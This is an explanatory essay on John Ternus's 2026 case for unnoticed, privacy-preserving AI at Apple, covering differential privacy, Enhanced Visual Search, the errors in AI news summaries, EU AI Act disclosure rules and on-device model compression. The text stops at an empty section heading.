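# John Ternus's case for AI that users do not notice and that keeps their data private

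## What Ternus said about AI in 2026

On 15 October 2026, TIME published a cover story about John Ternus, who had become chief executive of Apple six weeks earlier. Andrew R. Chow wrote the story, *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple* (2026), for the magazine's list of the year's best inventions, which included Apple's folding phone, the iPhone Duo. In that article and several other interviews that year, Ternus explained how he thinks Apple should use artificial intelligence. He holds that good AI improves a product people like without making them think about whether AI is at work. He also holds that Apple must keep users' data private, because AI that helps a particular person has to draw on that person's data.

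Ternus has spent his career on devices, and most of what he says about AI is also about devices. *John Ternus, the man stepping into Tim Cook and Steve Jobs' shoes* (Chan, 2026) described a 25-year Apple veteran who rose through the engineering ranks and kept a low profile until Apple announced in April that he would be its next chief executive. He succeeded Tim Cook, who ran Apple for 15 years and, as Fortune (2026) reported, stayed on as executive chairman. Ternus oversaw hardware engineering for the iPad and the first AirPods, and he had a large part in the Mac's move from Intel processors to Apple's own chips, according to Tom's Guide's *I interviewed John Ternus right before he was named Apple's next CEO*.

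Ternus often mentions two Apple products, Siri and Apple Intelligence. Siri is the voice assistant that Apple has shipped since 2011. It carries out spoken requests, such as setting a timer or calling a relative. Apple Intelligence is the name Apple gave in June 2024 to a set of generative AI features, which produce text or pictures. Much of it relies on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The centrepiece of the 2024 plan was a far more capable Siri. Apple released it as Siri AI in September 2026, after a long delay and with the help of Google's models. Fortune (2026) reported in June, when Apple first showed the new assistant, that it can draw on live information and on the data on a person's device.

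The privacy half of Ternus's view depends partly on where the model runs. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, which a processor has to work through to produce each piece of an answer. If the file is small enough for the phone's memory, the phone can run it as an on-device model, and the request need never leave the phone. The most capable models are far too big for that, so the phone has to send the request over the internet to a server, along with any messages or calendar entries the answer depends on. Whoever runs the server could in principle read or keep that data. Apple has used both arrangements since it introduced Apple Intelligence. According to Axios' *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* (2026), Apple claimed in 2024 that personal data would stay either on the device or inside a cloud system with its own privacy protections.

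### The TIME article

Much of Chow's article is about the folding phone and how Ternus works with Apple's designers. The passages on AI mix Ternus's remarks with those of Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, and with Chow's own summary, so telling them apart takes some care.

Chow asked Ternus about the language models behind Siri AI, which derive from Google's Gemini models. According to iMagazine's *John Ternus na okładce magazynu TIME* (2026), a Polish report on the article, he answered that Apple doesn't aim to make every part of a product, only the parts in which it can offer something truly different. He said it tries to put all its energy into the most important things.

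This treats a language model like a memory chip, as a part that Apple can get from someone else. The same rule can also lead Apple to make a part itself. It used to buy its Mac processors from Intel, concluded that it could do better, and now designs its own. So Ternus's answer implies that Apple gains little by building the best language model. But Apple may not have had a free choice, and if it couldn't build a leading model, it would have good reason to say that it didn't need to. Chow pointed out that Apple does train its own models but that they are a long way behind the leading ones, and Axios treated the reliance on Google as a necessity.

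Ternus told Chow that Siri AI's advantage is that a person's whole life is on the phone, and the assistant can use that data as nobody else can. Apple calls such data (messages, mail, calendar entries, photos and so on) "personal context". The argument is sound for questions about the user's own life. If someone asks which restaurant a friend recommended last month, even the best model can't answer without the messages, and a middling one that has them probably can. For a question about tax law or a bug in a program, the messages don't help, and the better model will give the better answer. Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*, published a day after the TIME article, interpreted Ternus as arguing that Siri doesn't need to win the AI intelligence race. That is true only to the extent that people mostly ask their phones about their own lives. The claim that nobody else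 can use such data in the same way is also open to doubt, since Google runs a phone operating system, a mail service and a calendar.

*Here's to the Normal Ones* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage by Chow that mentions privacy. Chow writes that Ternus and other Apple executives say they aren't concerned, and that amid a popular backlash against AI, their answer is a "modest but personalized and privacy-preserving" kind of AI, meant to be useful to ordinary people. The adjectives are Chow's summary of several people's position, so "modest" in particular should not be attributed to Ternus.

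The phrase that drew the most attention came from Joswiak, not Ternus. Joswiak contrasted ordinary people with Silicon Valley's "lunatic fringe". He told Chow that Apple doesn't make its products for devoted believers in AI who are chasing super-intelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He added that Apple likes these people and welcomes them as users, but aims to make AI better for everyone else. iMagazine noted that Joswiak never explained whom he meant. AppleInsider's *Joswiak: Siri AI is for everyday, not the AI 'lunatic fringe'* (2026) explained the remark by naming products, including the rival chatbots Claude and Grok. Heer joked that he hoped the fringe would be upset enough for refurbished Mac Studios, which are Apple desktop computers, to come back into stock, a fair reminder that the enthusiasts are customers too.

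Ternus's own argument in the passage is that even if other companies build super-intelligence, people will still want to talk to it on Apple devices. Chow thinks Apple risks being left behind if such AI transforms industry and society. The two disagree about how much a device is worth when the intelligence comes from somewhere else. If people can reach the same super-intelligence through any screen, or through a gadget that doesn't exist yet, Apple's popular phone is less of an advantage than Ternus supposes. On the possibility of a new gadget, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple SVP Greg Joswiak* that Joswiak said "We don't feel threatened" when asked about the hardware plans of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He reasoned that Apple can combine hardware, software and services into a better experience than anyone else can offer.

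### The remark to WIRED

Ternus made his plainest case for AI that users do not notice in an interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, after Apple's event for its new MacBook Pro in Los Angeles in the last week of October. Blake (2026) quoted the exchange in *Apple's New CEO Isn't Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI*. Ternus rejected two common opinions about Apple, that it is hopelessly behind with Siri and that it is cleverly sitting out the spending on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. "I really like where we're at," he said. He explained that Apple doesn't want to ship AI for its own sake, and that when the company gets this right, "people won't have to think about whether it was AI" or conventional software that did the work. He said what counts is whether Apple has built something they really love.

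Ternus said that users won't *have to* think about AI. The press often calls this idea "invisible AI", which overstates it, because he didn't argue that Apple should hide its AI or that people are better off not knowing about it. A feature can carry an AI label in the settings menu and still meet his standard, as long as nobody needs the label to use the feature. "Unnoticed AI" is closer to his meaning, which is AI that improves a product without users having to know or think about the fact that it's AI.

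Even on this milder reading, Apple's practice is mixed. It named its new assistant Siri AI, so everyone who uses it sees the term. An assistant that people have to talk to is also an odd example of technology that goes unnoticed. Ternus might reply that people notice Siri but don't need to notice what kind of software is inside. That would be consistent, but it would make his idea much less distinctive, since few people think about what kind of software is inside any product.

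### Earlier statements, from spring to September

Ternus was already making the same argument in the spring, shortly before Apple named him as Cook's successor. Mark Spoonauer of Tom's Guide interviewed him for Apple's 50th anniversary and asked about the company's thinking on AI. "We never think about shipping technology," Ternus replied. He said Apple always asks how it can use technology to ship amazing products. His example was live translation on AirPods, which helps the wearer follow someone speaking another language. Spoonauer concluded that Ternus had no interest in the arms race over AI models.

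In September, when Ternus and Joswiak spoke to TechRadar and Tom's Guide together, Ternus mentioned a second example, the iPhone Duo's Smart Take feature. According to TechRadar's *'I love this place; it's in my blood. Goosebumps'*, the phone in effect works out when its owner wants a photo, without an explicit instruction.

The two features go unnoticed in different ways. Someone who turns on live translation knows that a translation is under way but can ignore how it is done. Smart Take works without a command from the owner, which is closer to AI that disappears but also makes privacy more important. To choose when to take a picture, the camera has to analyse what is in front of it before anyone has asked for one. This is probably harmless if the analysis stays on the phone, but the owner has much more reason to worry if it doesn't.

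Ternus told TechRadar that this was "the most exciting time in my career to be building product" because of the opportunities AI presents, and that AI makes new kinds of products possible. He added that Apple has to be thoughtful and deliberate about AI.

Ternus had already put AI at the centre of his first product launch as chief executive, on 9 September. The News International covered the launch in *Apple's new CEO John Ternus says iPhone is the ideal device for AI* (2026), and Evans (2026) transcribed the opening in *This is Apple CEO, John Ternus' manifesto*. Ternus said that AI becomes more useful when it brings a person's life together with the apps, services and products they use every day. He called the device that would do this an "intelligent personal hub" and said its power came from combining broad new capability with "a deep understanding of your personal context". He then invited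 the audience to design the ideal hub from scratch.

Pixel Magazine's *Para John Ternus, o melhor dispositivo de IA continua a ser o iPhone* (2026) reports that Ternus began his description of the ideal AI device with something that is always with its owner and knows the owner's context. It needs a processor that can run AI models on the device, an internet connection for using models in the cloud, a large screen, good cameras and microphones, a battery that lasts the day, and close integration with other devices and services. TechRadar's interviewer briefly thought this sounded like a mythical AI wearable, but Ternus then said he was describing the iPhone. Popa (2026) put his answer in the headline, *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone*.

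Ternus's list is a nearly circular argument for the iPhone, because he wrote it himself and it describes a good phone. A designer who started from glasses, or from a pendant with a microphone, would be unlikely to put a large screen near the top. Ternus did give TechRadar a reason for the screen. He said people take in information far more effectively by eye than by ear, so he doesn't expect the phone to become less important. The list is more useful as a statement of strategy, because it includes cloud models from the outset. Ternus has never promised that all of Apple's AI will run on the phone, so his case for privacy also has to cover what happens on a server.

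Ternus discussed both unnoticed AI and privacy in an interview that same month, weeks before the TIME and WIRED articles. Mouloud Achour interviewed him for Clique, a programme on the French channel Canal+. The interview came out over the weekend before 21 September, according to *John Ternus talks CEO offer, AI potential, more in new interview* (Christoffel, 2026). *Neuer Apple-Chef Ternus* (Nicolas, 2026) summarised the part on AI for German readers. According to this summary, Ternus does not see technology as an end in itself, and thinks the features that count are those that make people more productive or more creative. He thinks users needn't always know whether AI is working in the background. He also thinks privacy becomes more important with AI, and that personal information on the iPhone should stay under the user's control as far as possible. Nicolas remarked that Ternus kept close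 to Apple's official language here, which is a good reason to treat the view as the company's as much as his own. Ternus himself said that he saw no fundamental change of course under his leadership.

Achour also asked about people who treat AI as a friend, a therapist or a romantic partner. *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is 'Not Designed to Be Your Friend'* (Blake, 2026) reports his answer in English as "Siri AI is not designed to be your friend." Ternus said it is an assistant and will "kind of resist" attempts to form a relationship with it, because Apple doesn't want to replace human relationships. This fits his case for AI that users do not notice, since a companion chatbot works only if the user pays attention to it as though it were a person, while an assistant that just does its job can be about as unobtrusive as a talking program gets.

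### Two claims to test

Ternus makes two claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that Apple's AI improves products people like without requiring them to know it is AI or think about that. The second is that Apple can let AI use people's personal data while keeping that data private.

The first claim needs tightening before anyone can test it. Ternus told Levy what happens "when we're doing it right". Taken literally, the claim could survive any failure, because a feature that drew attention for the wrong reasons would be one that Apple hadn't done right. The claim has to be about features that Apple has actually shipped or promised. It would count against him if people noticed the AI because it made mistakes, failed to arrive, or was so limited that they opened a rival chatbot instead. It's harder to say what would count in his favour, because users don't talk about a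 feature they never use any more than about one that works perfectly. His second standard is that people should love the result, so a feature passes if people use it and value it without needing to think about AI.

How people feel about the product has almost no bearing on whether the privacy claim is true. That depends on which data leave the phone and for which requests, who could read them on the server, including Apple's own staff and any supplier, and how long they remain there. It also matters whether anybody outside Apple can check these facts or has to take the company's word for them. Ternus's comparison of a language model with any other part that Apple might leave to another company is weakest on privacy. A memory chip doesn't send its contents back to the supplier, but a model running in another company's data centre could pass users' data to that company unless the system's design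 prevents it.

Either claim could turn out true without the other. Apple might build a private assistant that few people want, or a popular one that exposes users' mail. The claims also conflict to some extent. Ternus wants personal information to stay under the user's control, but people can't do much to control something they never think about. If users don't notice the AI, most of the protection has to be in place before they do anything, in the default settings and in the way the servers work, because hardly anyone will read a consent screen about a feature they don't know they're using.

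Ternus seems to accept such a limit himself. In early November he discussed agentic tools, which carry out a series of actions for a person instead of only answering. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported that Apple wants Siri AI to offer these tools, but not until it can be sure that users truly understand the risks. Users will evidently have to think about the AI before they can use it this way.

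## AI features that worked in the background, from 2016 to early 2025

The idea that good technology escapes notice is much older than Ternus's case for it. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's PARC research centre in California, wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." One of his examples was the electric motor. Around 1900 a typical factory had a single engine, which drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. Motors then became so small and cheap that engineers could put many in one machine. Weiser counted 22 in the shop manual of a typical car. He wrote that a driver who paid careful attention might be able to tell when each one was running, but that there would be no point. He attributed this more to psychology than to engineering. People stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough,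 so they can read a street sign without noticing that they are reading.

Apple's practice matches only a small part of Weiser's idea, because some of the software goes unnoticed but the device stays in plain view. Weiser wanted hundreds of small computers in every room, and he complained that even the most powerful portable computer "still focuses attention on a single box." The "intelligent personal hub" that Ternus described in September 2026 is a single box that people look at all day, so Weiser would probably not have chosen a phone to illustrate his idea.

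Weiser also warned that hundreds of linked computers that can sense the people near them could make earlier totalitarianism look like anarchy. He thought cryptography could keep the data private if designers built it in from the outset. He also liked a rule from Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world. A burglar can break through a locked door but leaves evidence, so by Morris's rule nobody should be able to get into a computer without leaving the digital equivalent of fingerprints.

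### Features that Apple seldom called AI

In 2016 Apple's Photos app began to recognise faces, objects and scenes, so a search for "beach" would find beach photos nobody had labelled. The iPhone's keyboard was already suggesting the next word. Its camera software combined several exposures into one picture and, on some models, blurred the background of a portrait. Apple marketed these features as photo search, QuickType and Portrait mode. When it named the technique, it usually called it machine learning. *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, an Apple support page for a feature released in 2024, still uses that term.

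These features were suited to working in the background because their mistakes did little harm. Someone who gets a silly word suggestion can keep typing, and someone whose photo search misses a beach picture can scroll to find it. Mistakes in camera processing are harder to notice because the owner never sees the picture the phone would have taken without it, but most people can at least judge whether they like the result. The features raised few privacy problems as long as the phone did the work itself. However, some of them improve only if Apple learns what large numbers of people do with their phones.

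### Differential privacy

Apple needs to learn which new slang words and suddenly popular emoji are missing from its keyboard suggestions. In 2016 it adopted differential privacy to do this instead of collecting what people type. Each phone adds measured random noise to its report before sending it, so Apple can learn statistics about the group but not any one person's answer. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists QuickType and emoji suggestions among the features that benefit.

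A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 users use a certain emoji, and that Apple wants to estimate this number. Each phone reports whether its owner uses the emoji, but it sends the true answer only with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer otherwise. Of the 300 people who use the emoji, about 225 have phones that report "yes". Of the 700 who don't, about 175 have phones that also report "yes", falsely. Apple therefore receives about 400 yes answers, or 40%. Because Apple knows the probabilities, it can work backwards. If the true share is p, the expected share of yes answers is

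0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.50p

and so p = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.30, which is the true share.

Apple learns much less about any one person. Of the 400 phones that reported "yes", only 225 belong to people who use the emoji, so a yes answer raises the probability that the phone's owner uses it from 30% to about 56%. Any owner could still plausibly deny using it. The random noise also makes Apple's estimate less accurate. With 1,000 users, the estimate will typically be off by almost three percentage points. With a million users, the typical error falls to about a tenth of a point, so a company with as many customers as Apple can add a lot of noise and still get an accurate estimate.

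The privacy parameter, epsilon, measures how much a single report can reveal. In the example, someone who uses the emoji is three times as likely to send a yes as someone who doesn't (0.75 against 0.25). Epsilon is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio, here about 1.1. At zero, the answer doesn't depend on whether the person uses the emoji, so Apple learns nothing. At 2, the phone would send the true answer 88% of the time, and at 4, 98% of the time.

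Repetition weakens the protection. If a phone answers the same question ten times with fresh noise, the ratio can reach 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000, and epsilon for the whole series is about 11. Anyone who could link the ten answers would have a very good idea of the truth. According to Apple's overview, the company addresses this by capping the number of contributions from each user, and it attaches no identifiers to them. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* reports that the system sets a daily limit for each use case and stays inactive unless the user opts in.

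Researchers had doubts about the settings. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) drew on configuration files from Apple's Mac system and from a jailbroken iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed. The researchers praised Apple for adding the noise on the device but objected that it was not open about how much privacy users were losing, and so could raise epsilon or the number of reports without anyone's knowledge or consent.

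They suspected that this was already happening. In a test version of iOS 11, epsilon for emoji had gone from 1 to 2, and a single report file could hold ten emoji records instead of one, which raised the possible total for emoji in one file from 1 to 20. Across all uses, the privacy loss that the system permitted each day had risen by at least 29. Because epsilon is a logarithm, a total of 1 allows a ratio of less than three to one, while a total of 20 allows one of nearly 500 million to one.

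Those are worst cases, which arise only if someone can tie all the records to one person and they all bear on the same fact. Apple's assurance that it attaches no identifiers is a reasonable answer to the worry, but it's a promise about how Apple will behave, and adding noise on the phone was attractive because users wouldn't need to rely on such promises. The researchers asked Apple to publish its algorithms and let users see and adjust the rate of privacy loss. Later in 2017, *Learning with Privacy at Scale* described the algorithms, but users could still only turn data sharing on or off, not adjust the rate of loss.

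Apple has since extended the method to Apple Intelligence. As MacStories explained, Apple asks devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics whether they have seen a particular fragment, and sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it.

### Enhanced Visual Search

Apple asked for permission before collecting these statistics, but not before switching on Enhanced Visual Search, which finds photos by landmark. Typing "Golden Gate Bridge" into the Photos app brings up pictures that show the bridge, even if they have no location data. The feature was probably released with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024, according to beSpacific's *Apple auto-opts everyone into having their photos analyzed by AI for landmarks*, an extract from a report by The Register. Most users heard of the feature only after 28 December, when the software developer Jeff Johnson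 wrote about it.

A phone can recognise a beach with a fairly small model, but Apple's list of the world's landmarks is too big to fit on it. The phone therefore has to use a server, and Apple designed the process so that the server never receives the photo. A model on the phone first estimates whether a picture is likely to contain a landmark. If so, the phone turns that part of the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking things, then encrypts it and sends it to Apple. The server compares the encrypted embedding with the landmarks on the list and returns an encrypted result. Only the phone has the key to decrypt the embedding or the result.

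The comparison is the surprising step, because the server has to match something that it can't read. Apple uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to do arithmetic on numbers while they remain encrypted. A toy version gives the idea:

- The embedding is the pair (3, 2). The phone encrypts it by multiplying both numbers by a secret key, 7, and sends (21, 14).
- The server's list has (5, 1) for the Golden Gate Bridge and (1, 4) for the Arc de Triomphe. To score each landmark, the server multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. The bridge gets 21 × 5 + 14 × 1 = 119, and the arch gets 21 × 1 + 14 × 4 = 77.
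- The phone divides both scores by 7 and gets 17 and 11. Those are the scores that the original pair (3, 2) would have produced, so the bridge is the better match.

This cipher is unsafe to use because anyone watching the server could see that 119 is more than 77 and guess the bridge. Real schemes add randomness so that nobody can interpret the encrypted scores without the key.

Apple added two protections to hide who sent a request. The phone sends fake requests along with the real one, which Apple describes as a form of differential privacy, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address from Apple. Apple also promises not to keep the request after returning the result.

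None of this satisfied the critics, who complained mostly about consent. Johnson argued that each user should decide how much risk to accept. He had no interest in the feature even if it worked flawlessly, so it offered him no benefit to weigh against the risk. Another developer, Michael Tsai (2025), granted that Apple was being thoughtful about privacy but called the protection only theoretical. He objected that the phone began uploading data about photos before the owner had ever used the search, so it could already have sent the data by the time the owner found the off switch. The uploads happened even for people who had chosen not to store their photos on Apple's servers. The discussion on Tsai's blog also included a line from an old Apple advertisement, "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone."

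Some of the suspicion dated from 2021, when Apple announced a plan, later abandoned, to check photos on people's phones against a database of known child abuse images. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), saw Enhanced Visual Search as more of the same because it scanned the user's data on the device and then contacted Apple. The comparison is only partly fair. Under the 2021 plan, Apple would have learned about people whose photos produced enough matches, whereas only the phone receives the results of Enhanced Visual Search. Still, users can't see what the phone is searching for, so they have to trust that a later update won't change it.

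If the encryption works as described, Apple has a complete answer to the charge that it was looking at people's photos, but a much weaker one on consent. Landmark search wasn't urgent. The phone could have waited until someone first searched for a landmark and asked for consent then, although that search would have been slow. Apple could reasonably reply that few people read consent screens and hardly anyone can assess homomorphic encryption, and it may well have thought this default was safe. But Android Authority observed that people often decide what they are comfortable with by whether the work happens on the device or in the cloud. Ordinary users can apply that test, crude as it is, and the default setting took the decision away from them.

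### False headlines under the BBC's name

Notification summaries, an early Apple Intelligence feature that condensed lock-screen alerts into a line or two, went wrong publicly at about the same time. In December 2024 some readers saw a false summary that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, but the claim appeared next to its logo in what looked like a BBC alert.

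Apple's AI news summaries produced several false headlines. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the feature had reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists summaries of BBC alerts that said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay and that named a darts champion hours before play began. In January, a summary of a Washington Post alert began "Pete Hegseth fired" before the Senate had confirmed him as defence secretary. Headlines are already very short, so a program that shortens them further is likely to drop a word on which the meaning depends, such as "warrant" in the Netanyahu headline.

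Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, the feature had about the best privacy an AI feature can have, but that privacy did nothing to make the summaries accurate.

The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* says the broadcaster complained in December and got no response until January, when Apple promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. Press groups replied that a clearer label would not correct a false headline. Apple then switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with the test version of iOS 18.3, and said they would return in a future update. Reporters Without Borders wanted them to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Apple could probably never meet that condition. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that, apart from human oversight,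 companies have no systematic way to guarantee that a model never makes things up. Willison also thought it irresponsible to leave headlines to a language model without human review.

For all other apps, Apple kept the summaries and made them easier to notice. It put them in italics, labeled the feature a beta, warned that summaries might contain mistakes, and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. The warning and the switch were improvements. Italics are a weak signal, because readers wouldn't know they mean a machine wrote the text unless someone told them.

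### Needing no attention and escaping detection

Weiser's driver could have noticed the car's motors but had no reason to, which is different from being unable to notice them. Not having to think about AI, as Ternus puts it, is convenient only if people can find out about it when they want to. Apple's features differ a good deal in whether users can detect the AI, refuse it and correct its mistakes.

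Word suggestions do well on all three. They appear above the keyboard, the user can ignore them or turn them off, and the user decides what to send. Enhanced Visual Search did badly on the first two. A phone's owner had no ordinary way to discover that the phone was contacting Apple about a photo, and an off switch is of little use to people who don't know the feature exists. By Morris's rule, the phone left no fingerprints that its owner would find. The feature did better on the third, because a mismatched landmark does no harm.

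The news summaries were optional, so refusing them was the least of the problems. Readers could easily miss that the BBC had not written the line under its logo, and they could correct an error only by opening the article, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing. The BBC was worse off, because it had never agreed to the feature and could neither see nor stop what individual phones displayed under its name.

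That month, Silicon Republic (2025) also reported that Apple had agreed to pay $95 million to American users whose conversations classic Siri had recorded after activating by accident. Apple said that it had never sold Siri data or used it for marketing. Even so, people can't object to being recorded if they don't know that a microphone is on.

How visible a feature should be therefore depends mainly on what happens when it fails. Word suggestions are often wrong but need no label. A feature that makes a mistake once in a thousand times may still need a prominent label if the mistake shows false news to people who trust the source. Apple has an incentive to use too few labels, because labeling every summary would weaken the impression that the product just works.

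### What European law requires Apple to disclose

The European Union now sets a legal minimum in Article 50 of its AI Act, which imposes four duties:

- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
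- Organisations that use emotion recognition, or that sort people by biometric data, must tell the people affected.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. The same goes for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a July amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That date has passed, so the whole article now applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

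These duties do not apply to most of Apple's older background features. Systems that run solely in the background fall outside the duty to inform, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, also exclude automatic text completion and search tools that retrieve information without generating or changing content. Enhanced Visual Search seems to be such a tool. Data protection law applies separately, and a European user with Johnson's complaint would have to rely on that instead. The Commission also exempts small photo edits from marking, including colour correction and background blurring, but not the removal of a person or object when this changes the picture's meaning.

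The European Commission lists AI summaries of text among the outputs that need a mark under Article 50, but it exempts very short outputs such as captions, and one-line alerts like the false headlines may be close to that limit. The mark is also meant for software to read, so a person glancing at a lock screen would not see it. The duty to label text visibly covers only published text, and the Commission gives a news summary that a chatbot produces for a single user as an example of unpublished text, so a summary that appears on one person's phone probably needs no visible label either. Apple's italics and warning, though weak, may therefore go further than Article 50 would have required.

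The law is much stricter about assistants. The Commission names voice assistants among the systems whose users must know that they are dealing with AI, and wants providers to rely on the exception for obvious cases only when there is almost no doubt. A notice does not count if users can easily miss it because it is in a manual or under layers of menus, or if it only refers vaguely to an "assistant". The name "Siri AI" is plainer, but it is unclear whether a name alone would satisfy a regulator.

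## How Apple runs language models on the phone

Enhanced Visual Search needed encryption, fake requests and a relay because the phone had to send something to Apple. When a model on the phone does the whole job, Apple receives nothing, so those protections aren't needed. The answer can also start quickly because the request doesn't have to cross a network and wait for a server, which makes the AI less noticeable as well as private. In *Foundation Models framework*, a page for app developers, Apple promises features that are private and work without an internet connection. Working offline also helps keep the AI unnoticed, since a feature that stalls whenever the signal drops soon makes people think about how it works.

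A phone has little memory, and Apple has built three generations of models around that limit. Apple (2024) described the first in June 2024. It consisted of a language model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model, also called weights), which ran on the iPhone 15 Pro, and a larger model for Apple's servers. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the second generation, describes an on-device model that had about as many parameters but took up less memory and could also interpret images. The third generation, which Apple built with Google, came out with iOS 27 in September 2026. It includes a new 3-billion-parameter model and, for devices with more memory, a 20-billion-parameter model.

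### Why memory sets the limit

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read nearly the whole model from memory. A larger model therefore writes more slowly, and it may not fit on the phone.

At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, 3 billion parameters take up 6 GB. Many of the phones that run Apple Intelligence have 8 GB of memory, which the model has to share with the operating system and every open app. At 2 bits each, the same parameters take up 0.75 GB. The model also runs faster at 2 bits, because the phone has to read all the parameters from memory to produce each token. If the phone can read 60 GB per second, the 6 GB model can produce at most 60 / 6 = 10 tokens a second, and the 0.75 GB model at most 60 / 0.75 = 80. A 40-token email summary would then take at least four seconds at 16 bits and at least half a second at 2 bits.

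Apple's figures for 2024 are consistent with this. Its first on-device model used an average of 3.7 bits per parameter, or about 1.4 GB in all, which would allow about 43 tokens a second at the same memory speed. Apple reported 30 on the iPhone 15 Pro. The phone reads a request much faster than it writes the answer, because the processor can work on many tokens of the request in each pass through the model. Apple reported a reading time of 0.6 milliseconds per token, so a 1,000-token email thread would delay the start of the answer by 0.6 seconds.

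The phone can also generate text faster by using a very small "draft" model to predict the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all in one pass. If the first three predictions are right, the phone gets at least three tokens while reading the main model only once.

### Quantisation

Storing each parameter in fewer bits is called quantisation. Two bits can distinguish only four values, so every parameter must take one of four levels. In the 2025 model these are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale that a group of parameters shares. With a scale of 0.2, the available values are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so a parameter of 0.13 becomes 0.1.

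The scale is hard to choose when a few parameters are much larger than the rest. Suppose one parameter is 3 and all the others lie between −0.3 and 0.3. A scale of 2 fits the large one, but the available values are then −3, −1, 1 and 3, so every other parameter becomes −1 or 1. With a scale of 0.2, the large parameter shrinks to 0.3 and the others stay close to their true values. Apple's training process adjusts the scale too, so it can find the least harmful compromise.

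Rounding a finished model this crudely would still make its predictions much worse, so Apple rounds during training. The model makes its predictions with rounded parameters while the training program keeps precise copies and adjusts those. Over time the program finds parameters that work well once rounded. Normally it decides how to adjust a parameter by calculating how a tiny change in it would affect the error. But a tiny change usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the calculated effect would be zero and the program wouldn't adjust the parameter. Apple uses a standard trick to avoid this, which is to ignore the rounding in that one calculation.

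Apple's 2024 on-device model mixed 2-bit and 4-bit parameters. According to Apple's report, the 2025 model uses 2 bits per parameter, except in the table that turns tokens into numbers, which uses 4. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that Apple's on-device model uses a uniform 2-bit format, and this objection is correct for the 2024 model.

The 2025 report also shows that compression lowered the on-device model's scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the score fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it fell from 85.1 to 82.3. However, Apple (2025) said in a shorter article about the same models that compression improved the MMLU result by 1.5%. The report is probably more reliable because it gives the scores before and after compression.

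Apple compressed the server model less than the phone model because a server has more memory. It used a format that video games use to compress surface textures. The format packs 36 parameters into 128 bits, or 3.56 bits each. Apple's graphics chips already contain a circuit that unpacks it, so unpacking adds no work for the processor. The compressed server model scored less than one point lower on MMLU.

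### Adapters

A small model can't be equally good at everything, and a phone has no room for a separate model for each feature. Apple therefore uses one shared model and adds a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each task. The phone loads one adapter to summarise an email and swaps in another to rewrite a paragraph.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. An adapter is small because it stores its correction to each matrix as two thin grids, which are multiplied to get a full-sized correction. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000, which has 4 million entries, the thin grids could be 2,000 by 16 and 16 by 2,000. Together they have 64,000 entries, or 1.6% of the original number. A model with 3 billion parameters would have 750 matrices of this size, and correcting all of them would take 96 MB at 16 bits per entry. Apple says that an adapter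 of this kind typically takes up tens of megabytes.

Ten separate 2-bit models would need 7.5 GB, while one shared model with ten 50 MB adapters needs 1.25 GB. Apple also trains adapters on the compressed model, without changing the model's own parameters, to recover some of the quality lost in quantisation.

An adapter works only with the version of the model it was trained on. According to Simon's *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026), Apple gave app developers a toolkit in 2025 for training their own adapters, but dropped developers' adapters in its 2026 systems while still using adapters for its own features. He assumes Apple did this because every system update would have broken the developers' adapters. Developers also can't keep an old version of the model, as an Apple engineer confirmed in Apple's *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a forum thread from June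 2026. The engineer recommended that they test their apps for changes in the model's behaviour. A model update can therefore improve or worsen an unnoticed feature even if neither its user nor its developer has changed anything.

### Reusing stored results

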